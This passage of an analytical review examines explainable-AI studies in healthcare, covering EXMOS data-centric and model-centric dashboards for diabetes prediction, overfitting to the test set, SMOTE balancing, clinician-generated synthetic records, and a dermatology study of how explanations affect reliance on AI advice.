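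The efficiency figures appear to be the average time per user divided by the number of successes in the whole group. They cannot be seconds per successful attempt. Data-centric users spent an average of 635 seconds on the manual screen, so at 17.72 seconds per success, each would have had about 36 successes with only 26 clicks. If the data-centric group made 56 manual attempts, for example, and 64% succeeded, the figure is 635 ÷ (0.64 × 56) = 17.72. The other five figures can also be reproduced with whole numbers of attempts. Multiplying the manual-editing figures by the size of each group gives the intended measure: about 275 seconds per success for hybrid users, 443 for data-centric users and 1,140 for model-centric users. The groups stay in the same order, but the hybrid group's advantage grows.

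This reconstruction also puts the average number of attempts, manual and automated together, at about 3.9 for hybrid users, 3.2 for data-centric users and 2.0 for model-centric users. The extra attempts could be a benefit of the hybrid dashboard, if people who understand a problem better have more ideas for fixing it. But they also gave hybrid users more chances to succeed by luck.

Suppose the test set held a fifth of the records, or 154 patients. A user makes an edit that has no real effect on the model's quality, but retraining changes the predictions for ten of those patients, and each change is as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The displayed accuracy will rise 38% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one rise is 61% after two independent attempts and 85% after four. Participants kept their best result, so a series of such edits would usually have counted as an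 improvement.

This kind of luck probably does not explain the whole result, since hybrid users also succeeded in a larger share of their attempts. But that comparison is also imperfect, because attempts often build on one another. Someone who has already found a good setting can make another small change and record a second success.

Statisticians know this as overfitting to the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse (2015)* warns that it happens easily when analysts choose each new step after seeing the result of the last one, and offers an algorithm to prevent it. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter (2019)* works out how many test records people need when they revise a model repeatedly. If they use a fresh test set for each of *T* versions, a sufficient total is

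$$|D_{\text{test}}| \geq \frac{T \ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. To be 95% sure of an accuracy to within five percentage points, one version needs 738 records, almost the whole Pima dataset. Four versions need about 4,100. These are cautious, worst-case figures, but the displayed accuracy in EXMOS was clearly a rough guide.

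The researchers could have avoided the problem by scoring everyone's final model on a second, hidden set of patients. This would also show whether an edit had worsened anything besides overall accuracy. For example, a model can become more accurate by raising fewer false alarms while missing more women with diabetes, which would be undesirable in a screening programme.

### The workload of a hybrid dashboard

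Hybrid users reported a significantly higher workload than the others on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (p = 0.0019 overall). A randomly chosen hybrid user gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen data-centric user 76% of the time, and a higher rating than a randomly chosen model-centric user 80% of the time. The paper's text gives p = 0.0007 for the comparison with data-centric users, but its table gives 0.004 for that comparison and 0.0007 for the comparison with model-centric users. The table is probably right, because 0.0007 matches a group of 27 people. Both differences are significant either way, and the data-centric and model-centric groups hardly differed (p = 0.88).

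Hybrid users, who had more panels to look at, hovered over the explanations for about 135 seconds on average, compared with 64 seconds for data-centric users and 34 for model-centric users. They also spent longer on the panels they shared with each group, averaging 79 seconds against 64 on the three data-centric panels and 55 against 34 on the two model-centric ones. Seeing both kinds of explanation may have made each more interesting, or harder to understand. The difference could also have arisen if the least patient hybrid users had dropped out. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the combination can overwhelm users at first but then lets them edit faster. Hybrid users did spend less time on the manual screen on average, at 527 seconds against 635 and 680 for the other two groups, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29).

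Explanations do not always add to users' workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do (2025)* had people do an optimisation task before and after receiving explanations. With rule-based explanations, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100, effort from 60.8 to 54.5 and frustration from 49.5 to 40.4. The overall workload index barely changed, from 43.0 to 42.6, because participants rated their own performance higher with the rules (53.1, up from 33.8) and the index counts a higher rating as more workload. When the performance scale is reversed, so that a high score means poor performance, the index falls from about 48 to 42.

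A mistake like this would also distort a comparison between dashboards. The EXMOS questionnaire asked participants how successful they had been. If a high rating raised the workload score, hybrid users would have scored higher partly because they had done well. The separate ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration are therefore more informative than the total workload score.

The rules study compared explanations with none, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a second kind. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems (2025)*, a study of breast cancer care, is closer to that question because it varied the level of detail. It found that explanations had the most potential to reduce mental load when they were concise, visually clear and limited to relevant information. *Engaging with AI (2025)* estimated how much information users had to process with each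 of six explanation mechanisms. Accuracy rose significantly with visual explanations and with a simple display of the AI's confidence, which had a low information load. The mechanism with the highest load used questions to make users reflect and, according to the paper, probably overloaded them. But answering questions differs from reading another chart, so the amount of information may not have been the only cause.

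In EXMOS, the extra work came with better results than the model-centric group's, and probably better than the data-centric group's. That extra work is reasonable for someone who spends an afternoon correcting a dataset, but it would be much less attractive to the doctor in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews, who had no time for back-and-forth with a system.

### Null results for trust and understanding

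The three groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.85), perceived understanding (p = 0.85) or objective understanding (p = 0.67). Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the hybrid dashboard's higher workload did not harm trust or understanding. The observed differences were small, but the study was not large enough to rule out moderate ones. With groups of 18 and 25, a true difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before correcting for three comparisons. Statisticians usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

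In the abstract of *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, an earlier summary of the same studies, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023) write that the hybrid dashboard was the most effective at "fostering trust, improving understandability" and improving the model. The experiment supports only the claim about improving the model.

The test of objective understanding was also unlikely to find a difference between the groups. Seven of its eight questions were the same for everyone and came with a picture of the relevant display. Three of these were about the accuracy figure. One tested whether participants knew that a model with 82% accuracy should be right for about 820 patients in 1,000. The other four were about the variables and the editing controls, which all the groups had used. Only the eighth question depended on the group's dashboard. Model-centric users had to find the second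 most important risk factor that patients could control, and data-centric users had to say which variable could harm the model's accuracy. Hybrid users answered both for half a mark each.

Someone could therefore have learned a lot from the SHAP scores or the data-quality panel and still gained no more than one mark. A better test would ask every group the same questions about both the data and the model, such as which variable has the most false values and how much the model relies on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare (2025)* includes another option, which compares how important people think each input is before and after they see an explanation.

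### Why interviewees wanted more than a ranking of risk factors

The researchers interviewed 30 more people from the same faculty, ten for each dashboard. After a demonstration and five minutes of exploring the system, participants talked about what they had understood and what they could do with it. The interviews averaged about 35 minutes. Sixteen participants thought that global model-centric explanations were insufficient on their own and gave them little to act on.

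One reason was that they already had views about which variables mattered. A participant who saw glucose as the most important sign of diabetes said that some specialists might care about insulin but that nurses did not. A SHAP ranking either matches what she already believes or conflicts with it, with no reason given. She might still learn from the ranking that the model relies on something odd, but she would need to read it as a description of the model, not of diabetes.

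Others wanted to know which risk factors to target to help a patient. Neither a global ranking nor a histogram of the training data shows this. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend showing how each factor raises the risk of disease instead of giving only a percentage for its importance. This would be clearer, but a factor that raises the predicted risk doesn't necessarily cause the disease, as with insulin in Carriero and colleagues' simulation.

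The most relevant complaint for this task was that the model-centric panels did not explain the effect of an edit. One participant could see that the accuracy and the explanations had changed, but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Removing the zeros from blood pressure shifts the SHAP scores by amounts that are hard to interpret, whereas the distribution chart loses its bar at zero. Fourteen participants said data-centric explanations helped them understand the system after they had changed the data.

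That feeling of understanding can mislead too. One participant trusted the system more after removing the extreme values, because they no longer saw them on the screen. But deleting outliers makes a chart look cleaner whether or not it improves the model's predictions. If the outliers were real patients with unusual measurements, the model may now be worse for people like them.

The count of 16 also needs careful interpretation, because only ten interviewees used the model-centric dashboard and at least six of the 16 had therefore seen a different one. Interviewees with the hybrid dashboard could judge how much the SHAP panel and rules added, but those with the data-centric dashboard had used neither. The comments are therefore more useful for explaining how model-centric panels disappoint people than for estimating how many people they disappoint.

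### Two kinds of explanation or simply more explanation

The hybrid dashboard had five panels, the data-centric one had three and the model-centric one had two. The groups' success rates followed the same order. Hybrid users may have done better because they had both kinds of explanation, or just because they had more information. Similarly, data-centric users may have done better than model-centric users because of the kind of explanation they saw, or just because they had an extra panel.

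There is a good argument that the combination itself helped. A user who knows that half the insulin values are false still has to decide whether to drop the variable, and that depends partly on how much the model gains from it. The data-quality panels show the fault and the SHAP panel gives an idea of the cost of removing it. A third chart of the insulin values would not do this. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI (2025)* expresses the distinction as information gain. The gain from adding explanation *Y* to explanation *X* is

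$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part that *X* already contains. Key Insights and the distribution charts both report extreme values, so they overlap a good deal. SHAP scores overlap much less with either of them. The measure also assumes that *H* grows more and more slowly as an explanation gets longer, because people find the additional information harder to process.

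This makes the hybrid result plausible, but to test it researchers would have to keep the amount of information roughly constant. One group could see a distribution chart and a quality rating, another SHAP scores and decision rules, and a third a distribution chart and SHAP scores. Each group would have two panels, so if the third group did best, the number of panels could not be the reason.

EXMOS also had no group without explanations, which Bhattacharya and colleagues justify by citing earlier studies that left out such a group. Without one, we can't tell whether users of the model-centric dashboard would have done equally well with only the editing screens. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection (2025)* includes a group without explanations and compares it with groups that saw explanations of the content of possible misinformation, of its social context, or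 of both. The combined version still contains more information than either single one, so any benefit from combining them could come from the extra information.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves performance on a particular decision. It separates the explanation's actual effect on people from the best that anyone could achieve with it. In EXMOS, a user with enough time could reach a high displayed accuracy without explanations by trying one setting after another and checking the result. The dashboards could shorten this search, which mattered because participants had only 15 minutes. With a whole day, the groups might have reached much more similar accuracies. If accuracy were measured on a hidden set of test patients, understanding would matter more, because trial and error against the displayed accuracy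 would be less likely to succeed.

We also can't assume that lay users would benefit in the same way. The nurses could use the charts because they already had a good idea of which values were plausible. Someone without that knowledge might benefit little from the hybrid dashboard despite all the extra workload.

### Guidelines for hybrid dashboards

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining data-centric and model-centric explanations and spreading them over several screens. The first screen would summarise how many patients are in the data, what the variables mean, what the model predicts and how well it performs. It could also describe how the data was collected; seven interviewees thought this would increase trust. Later screens would give fuller explanations, with technical details available on request.

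Only three interviewees raised the idea of starting simply, and the experiment did not test it. The hybrid dashboard that did best showed all five panels at once. A summary screen might lower the workload, or it might make busy users miss a panel that would have helped them. In Anik and Bunt's latest experiment, hiding details until people asked for them did not effectively reduce the load.

The advice on data quality has more support. Nineteen interviewees said openness about problems in the data was important for understanding and trust, while 13 said this information was crucial for medical researchers but less relevant for healthcare workers. Ten said both. The researchers therefore suggest putting the details outside the main dashboard, in a place where doctors, lead nurses and researchers who make decisions about the data can look them up. Health workers in a clinic would not have to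 read them, but should still see a short warning if a problem affects the predictions they use. For example, a nurse should be told that nearly half the insulin values are missing, but doesn't need an explanation of skewed distributions.

Eleven interviewees thought local explanations would make the global ones more useful. One wanted information about individual patients to plan their care. Local explanations could also help users edit the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest letting users open the records that satisfy a decision rule, so they can check whether the rule describes believable patients. They also suggest highlighting an abnormal value in one patient's record beside the distribution for all patients. If a single patient has a blood pressure of zero, the user can remove that record. If hundreds of patients have an insulin value of zero, the variable itself is the problem,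 and removing those patients would do more damage than removing the insulin variable.

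## Healthcare experts changing the training data

An explanation is actionable for a patient if it identifies something in her life that she can change, such as how much she exercises. A data-centric explanation is actionable for a nurse working on the model if it reveals a fault that she can recognise and that the system lets her correct. For example, a histogram with a tall bar at zero is actionable if there is a control beside it for removing the zeros. If the nurse sees the same histogram in a finished product, she can only trust the product less or complain to its developers.

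### Setting limits and approving corrections

EXMOS users could choose variables and set limits by hand, which let healthcare workers use what they know about the measurements. For example, a healthcare worker can set a minimum blood pressure that excludes the zeros but keeps patients with very low blood pressure. An outlier-detection algorithm selects values by their distance from the others, so it may also flag a genuine but extreme insulin reading.

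Automated editing takes less effort. The user approves or rejects a ready-made correction for outliers, class imbalance or correlated variables, but can't adjust it. For example, if BMI and skin-fold thickness are closely correlated, the algorithm might drop BMI even though a nurse would rather keep it because her clinic routinely measures it.

Some corrections also have side effects that a healthcare worker is unlikely to foresee. To balance the classes, SMOTE picks a patient *i* from the smaller class and a similar patient *j* from the same class, and creates an artificial patient somewhere between them:

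$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose one diabetic woman has an insulin value of 0 because her measurement is missing, and another has a real value of 160. SMOTE could create an artificial patient halfway between them, with an insulin value of 80. That value would look plausible on a chart, even though it was partly calculated from a false zero. The user should therefore deal with the false zeros before approving SMOTE.

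Balancing also distorts the predicted risks. The Pima data contains 268 women with diabetes and 500 without. If an algorithm makes the classes equal, the model trains on data in which half the women have diabetes, and its predicted odds of diabetes rise by a factor of roughly 500/268, or 1.87. A woman whose true risk is 20% will see a figure of about 32%.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested SMOTE and two simpler balancing methods on ten clinical datasets, including the Pima data. None made models systematically better at ranking high-risk patients above low-risk ones, and all three generally made the risk estimates less accurate. A review of SMOTE's history, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered had reported whether predicted risks matched observed ones. The quality score in EXMOS counts class imbalance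 as a fault, so a user who approves the correction can raise the score while making the risk estimates worse.

### Manual against automated editing

In EXMOS, manual edits succeeded more often than automated ones, but users had chosen freely between them. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert removed that choice in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* by randomly assigning 37 participants to manual editing and 37 to automated editing. The participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetic patients, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

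All participants used the same Pima data and the same hybrid dashboard, which had the five panels from EXMOS. The experiment therefore tests how much control to give users, and provides no evidence on whether hybrid explanations are better than data-centric or model-centric ones. Participants answered questions about the system, spent up to ten minutes editing the data and retraining the model, then answered questions again.

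| Outcome | Manual group | Automated group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved accuracy | 84% | 67% | p ≈ 0.10 (calculated here) |
| Effectiveness (share of attempts that improved accuracy) | 0.71 | 0.51 | p = 0.005 |
| Change in objective understanding | Rise, p = 0.019 | Rise, p = 0.093 | p = 0.68 |
| Change in trust | Slight rise, p = 0.79 | Slight rise, p = 0.40 | p = 0.896 |

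The best evidence for manual editing is the models' final accuracy. If we pair each manual user with each automated user, the manual user has the more accurate final model in 77% of the pairs (p < 0.001). The percentages of people who improved the model at all are less conclusive, because they correspond to about 31 people versus 25. The published p-value for effectiveness appears to be one-sided, like those for hovering time and retraining attempts. A two-sided test gives about 0.01, which is still significant.

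Manual users clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often, so extra attempts probably do not explain their success. However, the tools differed in the corrections they offered as well as in the amount of control they gave. Only the manual group could drop a variable of their choice or exclude a range of patients. The automated group had a fixed list of corrections, some of which may do little for accuracy, so a better list might have narrowed the gap between the groups.

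The table shows a significant rise in objective understanding only in the manual group, but this does not establish that manual editing teaches people more than automated editing. The same limitation applied when healthcare workers and patients were tested separately against the 80% target. Suppose the manual group gains 0.47 points on average and the automated group 0.34, each with a standard error of 0.20. The p-values are then about 0.02 and 0.09, close to the real ones. The difference between the groups is only 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance.

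The gains of the two groups were not significantly different (p = 0.68). If the researchers listed the groups in the same order throughout, the manual user had a larger gain than the automated user in 47% of pairs, which slightly favours the automated group. We also can't be sure that editing caused the rise within the manual group, because participants answered the questions twice and had more time with the dashboard in between, and no group spent that time just reading it.

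Perceived understanding rose by about 5% more in the automated group. The published p-value for this difference is 0.09, but the test statistic reported with it corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

In their comments, participants in both groups valued being able to change the data, but some manual users were uneasy about it. One wrote, "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly". In the EXMOS interviews, six of the ten people who had used the model-centric dashboard also worried that wrong edits would lead to bad predictions. They had not seen a panel on data quality before editing, which may have added to their doubts.

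### Creating records for under-represented patients

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) had healthcare workers guide an algorithm that creates artificial patients for groups that were barely represented in the data. Limits and filters can't help these groups. The study's diabetes model used 17 variables from 4,303 patient records and was 93% accurate.

The researchers measured under-representation in two ways. The representation rate of a group is its size divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable:

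$$r_g = \frac{n_g}{\max(n_1, n_2, \dots)}$$

With 500 mild cases of a disease, 250 severe ones and 150 moderate ones, the rates are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. Coverage measures whether each group reaches a minimum size. If the minimum is 200, the moderate cases fall short.

Users began with charts showing how many patients were in each group and how accurate the model was for them. They then chose groups and how many new records to generate. CTGAN, the algorithm that generated the records, trains one neural network to produce artificial records and another to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make them more convincing. Users could filter, edit or delete the results. They could also change a value in an artificial record and see how the prediction changed, which is model-centric information. This made the interface a hybrid. All the participants used it, so this study did not compare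 kinds of explanation either.

The participants were 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers. They had up to 30 minutes to improve representation without harming accuracy or data quality. Thirty-one of the 35 raised both representation scores, with the representation rate rising by about 4% on average and coverage by about 6%. Physicians improved the representation rate more than the other two groups did. Physicians also gave nearly equal attention to all types of variable, whereas nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measurements.

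These scores depend only on the number of records. Adding 350 artificial moderate cases to the example above would raise their representation rate from 0.3 to 1.0 even if every new record were nonsense, and there would still be only 150 real patients. To find out whether the model became fairer, the researchers would need to compare its accuracy for real patients in each small group before and after the data changed. They report accuracy only for the model as a whole.

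By that measure, 24 participants improved the model, by an average of 2.1%, and the other 11 ended with the same result they started with. An automated search reached 93.8%. Bhattacharya and colleagues put the participants' average lead over the search at 1.3%, but this seems to hold only for the 24 who improved the model. Across all 35, the lead is about 0.6 percentage points. The comparison also favours the participants, because the search aimed to maximise the representation scores, while the participants could also watch the accuracy.

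Participants who improved accuracy made about as many edits to the records as the others, but concentrated more on diagnostic measurements. The artificial data was worst when someone asked for many more records than there were real patients in the group. One participant who had done this found measurements that contradicted one another and corrected them by hand, a task for which clinical knowledge is clearly useful.

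One weakness is that it may lead people to change good records to match a bad model. The screen displayed the current model's accuracy on the artificial records, and the same participant noted that "after editing them, the estimated scores improved". But a low score may mean either that the records are wrong or that the model predicts poorly for this group, which is the problem the records were created to address.

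Experts can also introduce their own expectations into the data. One participant corrected records that combined a very low BMI with very high blood pressure, because patients with a low BMI generally have low blood pressure. But some thin people have high blood pressure, and a model trained without their records may predict badly for them. Correlations between variables increased after the editing, and the researchers suggest this made the data more realistic. They would need data from a separate set of real patients to tell whether it did, or whether the participants had exaggerated a pattern they expected.

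Trust rose by about 7% after the task (p = 0.009), unlike in the experiment with 74 people. The study had no comparison group, so the increase could have come from the explanations, the editing or participants' growing familiarity with the system.

### Raising accuracy by removing difficult patients

A user with sliders and an accuracy figure can easily raise the figure, even without intending to cheat, by removing the patients for whom the model makes the most mistakes. *Orbit* (2024) describes a "local decision pitfall", in which people who choose a model's features generalise too much from one observation. A nurse who notices a few wrong predictions for very old patients might similarly decide that such patients don't belong in the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues themselves used excluding patients over 80 as an example of what the manual controls in EXMOS could do.

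Suppose a clinic tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are over 80. The user removes everyone over 80 from the training data and retrains the model. These invented figures show the share of correct predictions.

| | 80 or under (900 patients) | Over 80 (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 55% | 82.0% |
| After | 86% | 48% | 82.2% |

If the filter also removes older patients from the test data, the screen will show accuracy rising from 82% to 86%. Nearly all of this gain comes from no longer testing the model on the difficult cases. If the test data still includes everyone, the screen will show 82.2%. This figure is accurate, but it is still higher than 82%, so the user will probably keep the change even though the model has become only slightly better for 900 patients and considerably worse for the other 100.

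Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert do not say whether users' filters in the 74-person study also applied to the test data. If they did, some of the manual group's advantage could have come from an easier test, since the automated group had no sliders for excluding chosen patients. If they did not, overall accuracy could still have risen while falling for a small group of patients.

Removing a group of patients from the data is reasonable when the clinic will never use the model for them. One interviewee in the EXMOS study preferred manual editing because it could give more reliable results for a specific group of patients. The system should then make no predictions for anyone outside that group. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising medical prediction models, defines the risk of bias in terms of a model's performance in its target population. By that standard,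 a user who narrows the test data without narrowing the model's intended use gets a biased estimate of its performance.

Artificial records can also make test results misleading. If someone balances the data before setting aside the test patients, an artificial training patient may be a near copy of a test patient. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this with random data, from which no model can learn anything. Models still appeared to predict much better than chance when the data was balanced first. The guidelines in *Explanatory Debiasing* avoid this problem by adding generated records only to the training data and testing the model on separate, unaltered data.

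### Peer approval, rollback and warnings

Four of the 30 EXMOS interviewees wanted groups of colleagues to make or approve edits. One described a system in which anyone could suggest a change, and responsible nurses and doctors would try it before accepting or declining. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend this approach, and the later paper adds that machine-learning experts should take part. None of these studies tested the approach.

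Peer approval would probably catch an absurd limit or the accidental removal of half the patients. It is less likely to catch a mistaken belief that the reviewers share, such as the idea that thin people don't have high blood pressure. Reviewers who see the same charts as the user are also not fully independent of her. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) describes a related danger, in which a user sees a pattern in the training data and gives it back to the system as if it were her own knowledge, so the same evidence counts twice. Reviewers should therefore give their opinion on a limit before they see how it affects accuracy.

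Reviewers would also have to separate general improvements from personal preferences. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) tries to do this with clinicians' edits to hospital summaries written by a language model. An automated tagger labels each edit, and one version of the training data leaves out edits that reflect only one clinician's preferences. A similar label on edits to a diabetes dataset could help reviewers see that a nurse removed the insulin variable because she does not use it in her work, rather than because half the values are missing.

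Rollback lets users return to an earlier version of the data. Three EXMOS interviewees asked for a history of changes with this feature, and both papers on steering recommend it. It makes mistakes easy to undo, but users have to notice them first. In the example above, the accuracy figure rose, so nobody would have a reason to go back. Rollback can even make overfitting to the test set worse, since it helps users return to an edit that scored well by chance. A full history would at least let a reviewer see how many attempts came before the chosen version.

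Six interviewees wanted the system to emphasise changes in the number of patients, and Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a warning when an edit removes a large share of the records. Such a warning would work well for insulin, where filtering out the zeros removes nearly half the women. It might not appear if a user removed the 100 patients over 80, who are only a tenth of the clinic's data. A more useful warning would name the group the edit would remove and show how accuracy changes for its members, using test patients whom the user cannot filter out.

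*Explanatory Debiasing* offers some evidence on how well warnings work. The system warned users when they asked for far too many records from a very small group, and again about possible bias before retraining, but let them continue. Some participants still generated more than 50,000 records from the 4,303 real ones, which slowed the system and left them with more artificial patient records than they could check. The researchers now recommend a strict upper limit.

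## Similar examples and heat maps for specialists and non-specialists

Most people who use a medical AI cannot edit its training data. They see a prediction about one case and must decide whether to accept it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect output or handing the AI a decision it should not make. Explanations are one proposed remedy, since a user who understands the basis for a prediction may notice when it is wrong. For this reason, the doctor in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews wanted to see training cases similar to the current one.

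Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and other institutions compared similar cases with three alternatives for diagnosing skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The participants were 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

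### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

| Condition | What the user saw | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | The AI's diagnosis and its confidence | None |
| Similar images | Three training images with the same diagnosis | Local, data-centric |
| Heat map | The patient's image, with influential regions highlighted | Local, model-centric |
| Language model | A short list of visual reasons for the diagnosis | Local, but neither data-centric nor model-centric |

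Each participant saw only one of these, and no condition combined similar images with a heat map, so the study did not test hybrid explanations.

To find similar images, the system used the classifier's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each image inside the model. It compared the patient's embedding *a* with the embedding *b* of each training image:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

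The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The system chose the two closest images with the patient's skin tone and the closest one with the opposite skin tone. Like training-data attribution, this method uses the model to choose the training examples it shows, but it does not estimate whether those examples affected the prediction.

All three images had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the user saw the mole beside three melanomas, even if the most similar image in the whole training set was another harmless mole.

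The heat maps came from a method called Grad-CAM. A layer near the end of an image classifier produces several grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. If *A*ₖ is one of these grids, *Z* is the number of cells in it and *y* is the model's score for the predicted diagnosis, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad \text{heat}(i,j) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Bigr)$$

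The weight αₖ measures how much the score would rise, on average, if pattern *k* were slightly stronger. The map is bright where patterns that favour the diagnosis appear. It shows which areas contributed to the score but not which features in them did, so a bright patch on the edge of a mole could reflect the mole's shape, its colour or a stray hair. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions rather than precise structures, and warns against treating such maps as proof that a model is reliable.

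The written explanations are the hardest to classify. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, with instructions to list the reasons for that diagnosis and nothing else. It had no access to how the classifier reached the diagnosis, so its text is an argument for the diagnosis and could have been the same for a different classifier that gave the same answer. An earlier system, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), diagnosed a melanoma only if it detected at least two characteristics of one. It then named those characteristics and marked them on the image, so its text did describe the model.

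Models newer than GPT-4V might not be much better at noticing a classifier's mistakes. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 biopsied lesions with six possible diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 84 correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed 85, compared with 125 for a small image classifier based on a 2015 design.

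### Moles and melanomas

The members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. They had first studied a common checklist of melanoma features, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. In half the conditions, people judged each image before seeing the AI's answer, which allows a comparison of each person's judgements with and without its help.

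Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a percentage point, which was not significant (p = 0.55). So the AI reduced false alarms, but there is little evidence that it helped people find cancers.

The next table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The physicians' results are for all images together.

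| Condition | Public, AI right | Public, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

With every type of explanation, the public gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice than with the prediction alone. The gap between right and wrong advice was significantly wider only with the language model's explanations (p = 0.035). The p-values were 0.46 for similar images and 0.79 for heat maps.

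Xu and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that designers might favour similar images for the public because they encourage active comparison instead of passive acceptance. Wrong advice did less damage with similar images than with the language model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39), and wrong advice did even less damage with no explanation.

One can also work out how accurate an AI must be before its advice helps more than it hurts. If correct advice raises accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, the two effects cancel when the AI's accuracy is

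$$p = \frac{l}{g + l}$$

This gives a threshold of 63% for the prediction alone and 61% or 62% for each of the explanations, assuming that people would react in the same way to a less accurate AI. The language model's larger losses do not raise the threshold because its gains are larger too. At the study's accuracy of 83.3%, someone who always copied the AI would have beaten the average participant by more than seven points. The public therefore accepted too much wrong advice and rejected too much correct advice.

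An explanation that makes people follow an AI's advice more often will raise their average accuracy if the AI is accurate enough, without making them any better at spotting its errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in clinical research, where explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

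The language model's explanations were persuasive even when their reasons were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation as low quality, people still gained about nine points more from the text than from similar images. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the text read "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the checklist that participants had just studied, which may have made such reasons especially convincing.

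### How resilient were the physicians?

The physicians had a much harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image with help from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was correct 16.1% of the time. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any of the explanations, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' medical expertise.

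That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on this task. Suppose that 40% of people adopt the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own, and 100 members of the public see wrong advice about a mole. If 70 were right beforehand, 28 switch to the wrong answer and accuracy falls by 28 points. Suppose also that 100 physicians see a wrong diagnosis, but only ten were right beforehand. Four of those ten switch, so accuracy falls by four points. Another 36 physicians replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, which does not affect accuracy. The physicians therefore look far more resilient than the public, even though they followed bad advice just as readily.

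The numbers were also small. With eight conditions of equal size, about 19 physicians would have judged the images first and then seen a given type of explanation. The AI was wrong about two or three of each person's images, for a total of about 48 judgements. At the average rate, only five or six of these would have been correct before the physicians saw the AI's answer. (The regression tables also include a category for physicians under 18, so at least one record is probably wrong.)

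Physicians were cautious about correct advice too. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images they saw, but they put the correct diagnosis first for only 33% of them. This caution might be wise in a real clinic, because the researchers had selected images to reach the 79% figure. The model's balanced accuracy, an average that gives each disease equal weight, was only 48% for the study's four main diseases.

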